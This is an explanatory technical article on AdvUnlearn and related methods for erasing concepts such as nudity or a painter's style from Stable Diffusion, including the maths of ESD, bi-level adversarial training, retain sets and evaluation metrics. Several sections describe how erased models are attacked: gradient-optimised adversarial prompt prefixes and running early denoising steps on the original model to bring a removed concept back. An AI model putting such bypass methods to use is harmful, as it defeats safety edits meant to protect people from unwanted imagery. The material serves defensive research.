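# Adversarial training of the text encoder for robust concept erasure in diffusion models

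## How a prompt becomes an image, and what concept erasure changes

Concept erasure, often called unlearning, means changing a trained image generator so that it stops generating a chosen concept, such as nudity, a painter's style or a kind of object. Interest in it grew with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose code and weights anyone can download. The first version came with a filter for sexual images, but anyone with the code can switch it off. Retraining the model on cleaned data is more thorough but takes a lot of compute. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that released the model, puts the training of version 1 at 150,000 GPU-hours. Retraining on filtered data also only partly removes the concept. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 risky prompts through two versions of Stable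 Diffusion. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0, which was trained on data with explicit images filtered out, still produced 417.

Erasure methods instead fine-tune the existing model, which usually takes about an hour of computation rather than months. They mostly work on ordinary prompts, but a suitably altered prompt, called an adversarial prompt, often brings the concept back. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, a method that searches for such prompts during training and updates the text encoder to resist them. It does not change the network that makes the picture.

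### One prompt, step by step

Stable Diffusion v1.4 contains three neural networks: a text encoder, a denoiser (a U-Net) and an autoencoder. Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* uses the prompt "A picture of a puppy" as an example. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,408 entries ("puppy" is number 6829), and pads the sequence to 77 tokens. A lookup table then replaces each token with a list of 768 numbers, its token embedding, and the model adds a second list that encodes the token's position. At this stage, "puppy" has the same token embedding in every prompt.

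The text encoder adds context to each token. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes this encoder as a stack of 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network. The attention is causal, meaning that each token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The encoder outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, and all 77 go to the U-Net. The prompt can affect the image only through these vectors, so the encoder is a plausible place to block a concept.

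The image starts as random noise. To save computation, the model works on a compressed version of the image called a latent. For a 512 × 512 colour image, the latent is a block of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, 48 times fewer values than the image itself. At each step, the U-Net takes the noisy latent, the step number and the prompt vectors, and predicts the noise in the latent. A scheduler then removes part of the predicted noise. This loop runs 30 times in the notebook's basic example. Finally, the autoencoder's decoder expands the latent into pixels.

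Inside the U-Net, layers of cross-attention connect picture and text. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, write the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The queries Q come from locations in the latent, and the keys K and values V come from the text encoder's output; d is the length of a query vector. The attention layer scores how well each location matches each of the 77 tokens. The softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the values. A patch that is becoming an ear can therefore take most of its text information from "puppy".

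Training the U-Net is simple to state. Take a real image with caption c, compress it, add a known amount of random noise ε to get the noisy latent z_t at step t, and penalise the squared error of the prediction:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Here ε_θ is the network's noise prediction and θ denotes its parameters. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder jointly with the U-Net under this loss. For Stable Diffusion v1, however, CompVis kept the pretrained CLIP encoder fixed, so the U-Net learned to work with the vectors CLIP produced.

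One more ingredient matters for erasure, because erasure runs it backwards. A denoiser that simply follows the loss above tends to produce pictures that match the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, fixed this by training one network both with and without the condition, at random, and combining its two predictions at generation time:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right].$$

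The symbol ∅ stands for an empty prompt. The bracketed term is the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, and the guidance scale α multiplies it. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight w, where α = 1 + w.) At α = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at α = 1 the result is the conditional prediction. Values above 1 move the result further from the unconditional prediction. *Generative Models* (2026), a recent overview, explains that this makes the images match the prompt more closely but vary less. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. The model can make a usable unconditional prediction because CompVis dropped the caption from 10% of the training examples in the later stages of training.

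### Turning guidance against a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues, and AdvUnlearn takes its loss from there. Write θ₀ for the original model, which stays frozen, and θ for the copy under training. The aim is a model that makes an image x less probable the more recognisably it shows the concept c:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

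The exponent η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule gives P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x). Substituting this, taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x removes the constants and leaves

$$\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x)-\eta\left[\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(x)\right].$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scaling factor that depends on the noise level, an estimate of minus this kind of gradient. Replacing each gradient by the matching prediction gives the ESD target:

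$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right].$$

This is the guidance formula with α replaced by −η. The ESD loss is the squared distance between the edited model's prediction for the concept and that target:

$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\right\|_2^2\right].$$

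In a made-up example with two numbers per prediction, the original model predicts (0.2, 0.5) for the empty prompt and (0.6, 0.1) for "nudity". The concept's contribution is the difference, (0.4, −0.4). With η = 1, the target is (0.2, 0.5) − (0.4, −0.4) = (−0.2, 0.9). At the start of training the copy predicts (0.6, 0.1), so the loss is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, and fine-tuning reduces it. At generation time, guidance magnifies the reversal. With α = 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is (3.2, −2.5). A perfectly trained copy's is (−2.8, 3.5), provided its prediction for the empty prompt has not changed, which the ESD loss does not enforce.

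The method needs the concept's name but no photographs, because the edited model generates the partly denoised latents used for training. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 updates, each on a single latent, and changed only the U-Net. Their ESD-x variant updates the cross-attention layers, which suits a painter's style because the effect then depends largely on the painter's name appearing in the prompt. Their ESD-u variant updates the remaining layers, which suits nudity because it can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. However, using ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style also damaged other artists' styles.

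On the 4,703 risky prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Objects were harder to erase without affecting other classes. Averaged over ten classes, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2%, but its accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches were the least affected by erasure. The classifier still recognised them in 54.2% of images, and the edit sometimes removed the crosses but left the building. Raising η improves erasure but does more damage to other concepts. At η = 1, ESD erased 83% of nudity cases and lost 7% of accuracy on ordinary objects; at η = 10, it erased 92% and lost 34%. Nearly every erasure method since has some version of this trade-off. ESD is still a standard point of comparison, for instance in *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *Continual Concept Erasure in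 Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).

Training can lower the same loss by changing either the text encoder or the U-Net, because the prediction ε_θ(z_t, c, t) depends on the parameters of both.

### Why an erased model may still yield

Users can circumvent the erasure method of Gandikota and colleagues, who had written that this was not possible even with access to the weights. One way is to use an adversarial prompt, which is a prompt altered so that an erased model generates the erased concept again. It may be readable text with a few odd words attached or, when the attacker can feed vectors directly into the model, vectors that no typed text would produce.

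The ESD loss constrains the model's behaviour at one prompt, the concept's name, and relies on the change spreading to related wording. The change spreads only partly, which leaves an opening for attacks. A prompt enters the encoder as 77 × 768 numbers, and an attacker needs only one point in that space for which the U-Net still generates the concept. Whether such a point exists depends on how much the U-Net can still generate.

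Erasure can apparently leave much of a concept recoverable. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish avoidance, where the model steers away from a concept it could still produce, from removal, where it loses the ability. They erased ten objects and three art styles with several methods, then tried to recover them. With ESD-x, a classifier found the concept in 3.6% of images from plain prompts but in 65.9% after a search for a suitable input vector. Without any search, the concept returned in 37.8% of cases when the original model performed the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model did the rest. With direct gradient ascent, which trains the model to be bad at the concept, the same vector search recovered it in only 0.6% of images. But this method did far more harm to unrelated concepts; accuracy on them was 52.2%, compared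 with 71.3% for ESD-x.

The two categories are not sharply separated. STEREO, a method that trains against adversarial prompts found by search, resisted text attacks well, with only 3.7% succeeding, yet the concept came back in 21.2% of cases when the original model ran the first ten denoising steps. Resistance to adversarial prompts shows how a model handles prompts, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has lost the concept. A method that edits only the text encoder is always avoidance, because it leaves the U-Net's weights unchanged.

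How much an attacker can do also depends on access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the erased model's parameters and can compute gradients, which a search program uses to change the input so that it gets closer to the attacker's goal. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither parameters nor gradients, and can at most submit prompts and look at the images, or reuse attacks that worked on another model. Black-box attacks are the usual worry for a company that keeps its model behind a website. Stable Diffusion's weights are public, so white-box attacks are the realistic threat to it.

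### Adversarial training

The idea of training against an attacker comes from image classification, where tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to a person, can flip a classifier's answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence in a form that later work still uses:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

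In the inner problem, an attacker takes an image x with correct label y and looks for the change δ, within an allowed set S, that maximizes the classifier's loss L. In the outer problem, a defender adjusts the parameters θ to minimize that worst-case loss. In practice, training alternates between searching for a harmful δ against the current model and updating the model on the altered image. The search is repeated after each update because an attack found against earlier parameters is a poor test of the current ones.

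Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by up to a small fixed amount and searched for the worst change by projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, then pulls the result back into the allowed set S. They restarted the search up to 100,000 times on single images and kept reaching similar losses, which suggests it was finding nearly the worst case. Against their strongest white-box attacks, the trained networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Under black-box attacks, they kept 95% and 64%.

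Two limits carry over to image generators. Any protection the defender gains covers only the changes in S, and running an attack at every training step takes extra compute. Choosing S is also harder for text, because changing a single word can change a prompt's meaning, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a slight shift in brightness. AdvUnlearn still alternates between attacker and defender but gives them separate losses, using ESD's loss for the defender.

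### What the numbers measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts for which a detector finds the erased concept in the resulting image. Lower is better for the defender. ASR depends on the attack, since a stronger or less restricted search will score higher on the same model. Zhang and colleagues tested object erasure on 50 prompts per class and had checked that each prompt produced the object in the original model, so the unerased baseline is 100%. Each prompt accounts for two percentage points, so ASRs of 6% and 8% differ by only one image.

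The detector's mistakes also affect ASR. Zhang and colleagues used a standard image classifier to detect objects, and a classifier they had tuned on labelled artworks to detect painting styles. For nudity they used NudeNet, a neural network that looks for exposed body parts and sorts them into classes. Gandikota and colleagues' counts of 796 and 134 also come from NudeNet. It is more reliable for some classes than for others. Gandikota and colleagues noticed many false alarms for male genitalia, and when they checked by hand, they found that ESD had removed male genitalia completely.

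The remaining measures concern harmless prompts. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A fixed image-recognition network turns every image into a vector of features, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets of vectors:

$$\text{FID}=\left\|\mu_1-\mu_2\right\|^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

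A lower FID is better, and zero means that the means and covariances agree. FID describes a collection of images and can't be used to judge a single one. It can also make an erased model look better than it is. Gandikota and colleagues measured 14.50 for Stable Diffusion and a slightly better 13.68 after erasing nudity. They suggest this may be because their reference set, the photograph collection COCO, contains no nudity.

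FID values are comparable only within one study. For the same unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report 16.70, while Gandikota and colleagues (2023) report 14.50. Zhang's team generated 10,000 images and Gandikota's 30,000, and smaller samples tend to give higher values. The choice of reference images also matters. The gap can be larger. Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that steers the model during generation, had an FID of 18.76 at its strongest setting in its own paper and 25.29 when Gandikota and colleagues ran it. A two-point difference between tables in different papers may therefore mean nothing, although a two-point rise over the original model in the same table is informative.

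CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt by passing both through CLIP and comparing the two resulting vectors; higher is better. These scores are also hard to compare across papers, since the unedited model scores 0.311 in the 2024 paper and 0.1592 in the 2023 one. The measure is coarse, too. In the 2023 table, real photographs score 0.1561, slightly below the generated images, and a picture can score well with the wrong number of dogs in it. The more detailed tests TIFA and GenEval can catch that kind of error.

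## The min-max objective and the AdvUnlearn algorithm

AdvUnlearn trains on the ESD loss, but at every update it replaces the concept's name with an altered prompt that makes the current model generate the concept again. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier method, Receler, which adversarially trains small modules added to the U-Net. *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024), which appeared in May 2024, the same month as AdvUnlearn, introduced RACE, which applies adversarial training to ESD on the U-Net itself. Unlike RACE, AdvUnlearn has a retain set, a collection of harmless prompts on which a second loss keeps the model close to the original, and its final version trains the text encoder.

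### The attacker's problem and the defender's

The symbols c, θ₀ and θ again stand for the concept's name, the frozen original model and the copy under training. The attacker looks for a perturbed prompt c′ that makes the copy predict the same noise as the original model predicts for c. The inner attack therefore minimises

$$\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c')=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

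When this loss is small, the copy denoises under c′ much as the original model would under "nudity", so it generates a similar picture. The attacker needs no photographs because the original model supplies the target.

The defender takes the best prompt that the attack found, c\*, and adjusts θ to lower an unlearning loss ℓ_u on it. In the plainest version, ℓ_u is the ESD loss with c\* in place of the concept's name. The whole problem is then

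$$\min_\theta\ \ell_u(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\in S}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c').$$

The set S contains the permitted perturbations, which keep c′ close to the concept's own prompt. During training, the perturbation is a prefix that the attack learns in embedding space and places before the concept's name. The prefix doesn't have to match any real word, so gradient descent can adjust it in small steps. This makes the search much easier than one over real words, which has to jump between vocabulary entries.

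The made-up numbers from the ESD example show how the two losses interact. There, the original model predicts (0.6, 0.1) for "nudity" and the ESD target is (−0.2, 0.9). Suppose the copy has reached (−0.1, 0.8) for the plain word. The ESD loss is 0.02, and the erasure looks nearly finished. The attacker then finds a prefix with which the copy predicts (0.5, 0.2). The attack loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the concept is almost fully back. If the original model responds to the prefixed prompt as it does to "nudity", the target is still (−0.2, 0.9), and the ESD loss on the new prompt is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. The next update aims to reduce this large loss, whereas ESD alone would not have trained on the prefixed prompt.

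In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) treat this alternation as common to all adversarial erasure methods. One stage searches for an input that brings the concept back, and the other erases the concept. The methods differ in the loss they use at each stage, the kind of input they search over, and whether they update the text encoder or the denoiser.

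### Why the problem is bi-level and not strictly min-max

Adversarial training is often called "min-max" training, after the formula of Mądry and colleagues, but the name fits AdvUnlearn only loosely. Min-max training requires the attacker and defender to have completely opposing objectives, as *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (2023) notes. A bi-level problem only requires one optimisation to be nested inside another, and the inner one may have its own loss. In *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues state that, for image classifiers, the bi-level problem becomes the min-max problem when the attack loss is the negative of the training loss. Three of them later worked on AdvUnlearn.

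AdvUnlearn gives the attacker its own loss instead of the negative of the ESD loss. This keeps the search on prompts that bring the concept back. Maximising the ESD loss wouldn't specifically steer the attacker towards nudity. In the example, a prompt for which the copy predicts (1.8, 2.9) has an ESD loss of 2² + 2² = 8, more than six times the 1.28 that an exact recovery of the concept would give. But this prediction is also far from nudity, with an attack loss of 9.28, and would more likely ruin the picture than restore the concept. A defender trained on such prompts would waste updates on attacks that nobody would want to make.

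*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) makes the related argument that, for image classifiers, the attacker should look directly for a wrong label and the defender should optimise a separate objective.

The separate losses do make the mathematics less tidy. The best attack prompt c\* depends on θ, because any change to the model also changes which prompts defeat it. The exact gradient of the defender's loss therefore has two parts:

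$$\frac{d\ell_u}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta\,\ell_u(\theta,c^*)+\left(\frac{dc^*}{d\theta}\right)^{T}\nabla_{c}\,\ell_u(\theta,c^*).$$

The second part, called the implicit gradient, accounts for the attacker's response to the update. AdvUnlearn leaves it out and treats the prompt it has found as a constant. In true min-max training, Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut, provided that the search finds the worst case. But AdvUnlearn uses different losses for the attack and the unlearning, so the implicit gradient may not be zero, because c\* minimises the attack loss and generally does not maximise the ESD loss. The algorithm therefore solves the bi-level problem only approximately, and experiments are needed to determine how well it works.

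### Direct adversarial training of ESD

Zhang and colleagues first tried the simplest version, training the U-Net with the ESD loss alone. They measured robustness with UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack from largely the same group. They had not used this attack in training. For nudity, ASR fell from 73.24% with ordinary ESD to 43.48%. But FID, which was 16.70 for the original model and 18.18 with ordinary ESD, rose to 26.48, and images for harmless prompts became visibly less realistic.

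They attribute the damage to the ESD loss, which pushes the model away from the concept but has no term to preserve other images. The damage stays limited when training uses a single fixed word. But adversarial training keeps supplying new prompts, and the model must learn to change its output for each one. Harmless prompts probably share many of the features that these updates change.

Kim and colleagues found a second source of damage in the loss. The concept's prompt appears in both the copy's prediction and the frozen model's target in the ESD loss. FID was 33.12 when they put the perturbed prompt in both places, and 25.16 when they put it only in the copy's prediction and left the plain concept in the target. The second version was also slightly more robust: the success rate on nudity prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, was 5% instead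 of 8%. A plausible reason is that the frozen model's response to a perturbed prompt can drift away from the concept, so the target steers the copy away from the wrong thing. The formula of Zhang and colleagues puts the adversarial prompt in both places, and they don't compare the two versions.

RACE cut ASR for nudity by 30 percentage points against the leading white-box attack, about the same reduction Zhang and colleagues got from direct adversarial training. Both groups, using somewhat different attacks, found that adversarial training makes ESD on the U-Net clearly more robust but far from safe. Their separate FID measurements don't show which version harmed image quality less.

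### The retain set

To limit the damage, Zhang and colleagues borrowed an idea from image classification, where training on extra unlabelled images had improved both the accuracy of adversarially trained networks on ordinary images and their robustness. For an image generator, the counterpart is a set of harmless prompts, C_retain. The defender's loss becomes

$$\ell_u(\theta,c^*)=\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c\in C_{\text{retain}}}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\tilde c,t)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

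The second term penalises any difference between the outputs of the copy and the original model on a harmless prompt c̃. It is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, and grows as the ESD updates change the copy's output on harmless prompts. The weight γ sets how much this term counts relative to erasure.

The retain set contains 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object class]". The classes come from an existing image dataset, which is COCO by default and ImageNet in a comparison. A language model such as GPT-4 then removes prompts that could make the diffusion model generate the concept being erased. For an object, this means any prompt that would produce the object or one of its synonyms. Nudity needs a broader filter because the original model may generate it without being prompted to, so Zhang and colleagues told the language model to also look for prompts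 about attractive clothing or particular body parts.

The set is meant to preserve image generation in general, not to teach the model the particular objects it names. The paper shows reasonable pictures for test prompts outside the set, such as one with a cassette player.

On the U-Net, the retain term lowered FID from 26.48 to 19.88 but raised ASR from 43.48% to 64.79%. It undid about four fifths of the extra damage to image quality from adversarial training, and about seven tenths of the extra robustness. This version of AdvUnlearn was only a modest improvement on ESD. Zhang and colleagues got their much better main result, an ASR of 21.13% with an FID of 19.34, by using the same loss to train the text encoder instead.

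### One iteration of Algorithm 1

In this final version, only the text encoder's weights change. Write φ for these weights, T_φ(c) for the 77 vectors that the encoder produces from a prompt, and U for the U-Net. The copy's noise prediction is then

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)=U\big(z_t,\,T_\varphi(c),\,t\big).$$

The original model uses the same U-Net but the original text encoder weights φ₀, so the two models' predictions can differ only because of the vectors the encoder passes to the cross-attention layers.

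1. The algorithm draws a random starting prefix. It does this afresh in every iteration, so an attack from an earlier iteration doesn't carry over.
2. It improves the prefix by 30 steps of gradient descent on the attack loss, with a step size of 0.001. All network weights stay fixed during this stage.
3. It puts the finished prefix in front of the concept's name and computes the ESD loss, with erasure strength η = 1.
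4. It draws five of the 243 retain prompts, computes the retain term and adds it with weight γ.
5. It updates the encoder once on the combined loss, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001.

Training repeats this 1,000 times, for a total of 30,000 attack steps per concept. A faster variant takes a single attack step per iteration. The weight γ is 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects. Training produces a new text encoder, and Zhang and colleagues label their released models "unlearned text encoders."

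Freezing the U-Net means that its weights receive no updates, but the gradient still has to pass through it. Both losses compare noise predictions, and these come out of the U-Net. For the ESD part, with h = T_φ(c\*) for the encoder's output, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\varphi\,\ell=\left(\frac{\partial T_\varphi(c^*)}{\partial\varphi}\right)^{T}\left(\frac{\partial U}{\partial h}\right)^{T}\nabla_{U}\,\ell .$$

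The rightmost factor gives the change in the noise prediction that would lower the loss. The middle factor gives the change in the 77 vectors that would produce that change, and the leftmost gives the change in the encoder's weights that would produce those vectors. During the attack stage, the gradient follows the same path but continues through the encoder to the prefix at its input.

The encoder therefore learns which vectors make one particular U-Net avoid the concept. The training signal does not compare the vectors directly. A different U-Net might react differently to the same vectors, which matters for later attempts to use the encoder in other models.

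The attack also needs noisy latents. Yin and colleagues describe generating them by running part of the denoising process on the frozen original model, with the concept's plain name as the prompt. Each attack step draws one new noise sample and one new timestep between 1 and 1,000. This gives only a rough estimate of the expectation in the attack loss, which is an average over all such draws.

Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that a rough estimate may be enough. They attacked an ESD model at only one timestep and could still bring nudity back. The success rate rose when they chose timesteps above 500, where the latent is still mostly noise.

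Yin and colleagues tested how the rough estimate affects the attack. They ran three versions of a ten-step attack on each of three partly erased ESD models. One version averaged ten samples at every step, one drew a single new sample per step, as AdvUnlearn does, and one used the same sample throughout, as RACE does. They then used a CLIP score on a 100-point scale to measure how well the resulting images matched the concept. For nudity, the scores were 26.16, 23.35 and 22.64, respectively. For Van Gogh's style, they were 27.27, 27.24 and 24.77, so AdvUnlearn's scheme did almost as well as averaging. For churches, they were 25.23, 24.32 and 23.95, so the drop from averaging to AdvUnlearn's scheme was smaller than for nudity but larger than for Van Gogh's style.

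The experiment doesn't reproduce AdvUnlearn's attack exactly. It used 10 steps instead of 30, and its attack targeted the added noise itself instead of the original model's prediction. Even so, it suggests that the inner attack finds weaker prompts for nudity than a search using more compute would. An encoder trained on weaker attacks may remain vulnerable to stronger ones.

### How much the retain set decides

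Zhang and colleagues present the retain term as a way to protect image quality. Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, show that it also has a very large effect on robustness.

As expected, raising the weight γ from 0.1 to 0.7 in nudity erasure increased the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300, compared with 0.311 for the original model, but also raised ASR from 13.18% to 36.63%. Zhang and colleagues chose the default of 0.3 as a compromise based on results like these. Because that choice depends partly on the same attack they use to report the final ASR, the reported figure may slightly overstate the model's robustness.

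The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder with four retain sets of equal size:

| Source of the object classes | Language-model filter | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | No | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

ASR varies by 30 points across these encoders, and the highest is more than twice the lowest, but FID varies by only half a point. Checking only image quality would therefore show almost no difference between them.

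The percentages match 73, 64, 54 and 30 successes out of 142 prompts, which is also the number of I2P nudity prompts in Kim and colleagues' tests. The filter changed the result by nine images on ImageNet, and another training run might give a different gap. The difference was 24 images on COCO, which is harder to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

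The usual trade-off explains only part of the effect, since in the table a lower ASR always comes with a lower CLIP score. At γ = 0.7, the filtered COCO set gave a CLIP score of 0.300 and an ASR of 36.63%, both better than the 0.293 and 38.03% of the unfiltered COCO set at the default weight. The filtered ImageNet set had almost the same CLIP score, 0.299, but an ASR of 45.07%. Choosing better prompts can therefore lower ASR without lowering the CLIP score, which changing the weight alone doesn't do.

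Filtering should help because the retain term trains the copy to match the original model's output on each retain prompt. If the original sometimes produces bare skin for one of these prompts, the retain term trains the copy to keep producing it while the ESD loss trains the copy to stop. The remaining gap between the two filtered sets, 45.07% against 21.13%, is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of object classes is crucial, but they don't say what makes COCO's classes better.

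By comparison, cutting the inner attack from 30 steps to one raised ASR by less than 8 points, from 21.13% to 28.87%. How the perturbation is inserted into the prompt matters a good deal, since two other ways of doing it gave ASRs of 36.63% and 45.07%. The 21.13% ASR therefore depends on the particular combination of attack, weight and retain set, and adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee a similar result.

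ESD applied to the text encoder, with neither an inner attack nor a retain set, had an ASR of only 3.52%, but its FID of 59.10 shows that the images had become very poor. A low ASR is therefore easy to get with the encoder, but keeping the model usable is hard. Zhang and colleagues don't report ESD on the encoder with the retain set but without the attack, so we can't tell how much of AdvUnlearn's robustness comes from the search for adversarial prompts.

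Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, go further and argue against using retain sets at all. They argue that a small set cannot represent everything a model learned from a huge collection of images, that the results depend heavily on which prompts it contains, and that it may teach the erased concept back to the model. They replace it with a penalty on the distance between the new and the old weights, ½‖θ − θ₀‖², which needs no prompts. They found that the gradients of the erasure loss and the penalty still pointed in partly opposite directions for much of training, and their method adjusts the penalty's strength when this happens. Because they measured this conflict with the weight penalty rather than with retain prompts, it is only weak evidence of how strongly AdvUnlearn's two terms conflict.

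With the U-Net as the trained part, AEGIS had an ASR of 8.45% and an FID of 17.43, while the U-Net version of AdvUnlearn had 64.79% and 19.34 in the same comparison. This gap isn't strong evidence against retain sets, because AEGIS also searches for a better erasure target, a learned embedding that replaces the concept's name in the frozen model's half of the ESD loss. Adding only this target cut ASR from 76.05% to 26.06% for ordinary ESD and from 64.79% to 5.63% for AdvUnlearn. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the target, and a retain set doesn't appear to prevent a low ASR. The objection about sensitivity still holds, and AdvUnlearn's own table supports it.

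Other methods also use retain prompts but choose them differently. Yin and colleagues ask a language model for prompts similar to the concept and train the encoder to leave its vectors for them unchanged. This is meant to protect the concepts most likely to suffer from the erasure. AdvUnlearn's filter, by contrast, removes everything related to the concept from the retain prompts. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) criticises the reliance on fixed lists, whether people or language models write them. Its method queries the denoiser to find concepts close to the target, then builds one list to erase and another to retain.

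### LEAF, a robust encoder that erases nothing

A "robust" text encoder can also mean one whose output hardly changes when someone makes a small change to the text. This is the aim of LEAF, which Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, introduced for CLIP. They fine-tune the encoder f_φ on ordinary captions s with the loss

$$\min_\varphi\sum_i\ \max_{s'_i:\,d(s_i,s'_i)\le k}\left\|f_{\varphi_0}(s_i)-f_\varphi(s'_i)\right\|_2^2 .$$

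Here f_φ₀ is the original encoder and d is the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The attacker looks for the typing error that moves the caption's embedding furthest from its original position, and the defender trains the encoder to move it back. Both sides use the same loss, so this is a true min-max problem.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained on 80,000 captions and allowed one changed character at a time. Their attack tries a space in 50 random positions, keeps the most harmful position and then tries 50 random characters there. The attack is not allowed to create a new English word, because a change such as "boat" to "goat" alters the meaning and the encoder should distinguish the two. For the CLIP model whose text encoder Stable Diffusion v1.5 uses, the training raised accuracy at classifying news texts under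 a one-character attack from 44.7% to 60.1%. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell only slightly, from 74.4% to 73.9%.

The encoders also work in image generators. In SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model with two text encoders, LEAF made images match the intended caption better when the prompt contained one or more changed characters. The original SDXL produced completely different images for two of five sample captions with two changed characters each.

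LEAF does not remove concepts. It trains the encoder to keep the original embedding for the prompt "nudity", so the denoiser should still draw what it drew before. It also trains the encoder to give a misspelling of "nudity" the embedding of the correctly spelled word. In this respect, LEAF's goal is close to that of the attacker in AdvUnlearn, which is to make a changed prompt have the effect that the unchanged prompt had in the original model. LEAF pursues this goal by changing the encoder, while AdvUnlearn's attacker changes the prompt and its defender changes the encoder to stop the attacker from succeeding.

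AdvUnlearn's retain term has more in common with LEAF, because both train a model to keep its original behaviour on harmless text. But the retain term compares noise predictions for unaltered prompts, while LEAF compares embeddings and includes text with typing errors. AdvUnlearn's loss doesn't train the encoder to handle misspelled harmless prompts.

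## How well the erased models withstand adversarial prompts

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate text encoder to erase each of six concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4: nudity, Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object. They then attacked the resulting models with UnlearnDiffAtk. The attack success rate (ASR) was 21.13% for nudity, 2% for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches. Other groups have since tested AdvUnlearn on nudity and mostly found an ASR of about 1%. Their figures are lower because they mostly reused prompts made for a different model, which are much easier to withstand.

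### The 2024 tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4

UnlearnDiffAtk adds a few tokens to the start of a prompt about the erased concept, five for nudity and three for styles and objects. It uses the erased model's parameters to choose these tokens separately for each prompt, favouring those that help the model denoise a picture of the concept. The inner attack in AdvUnlearn's training has a different objective.

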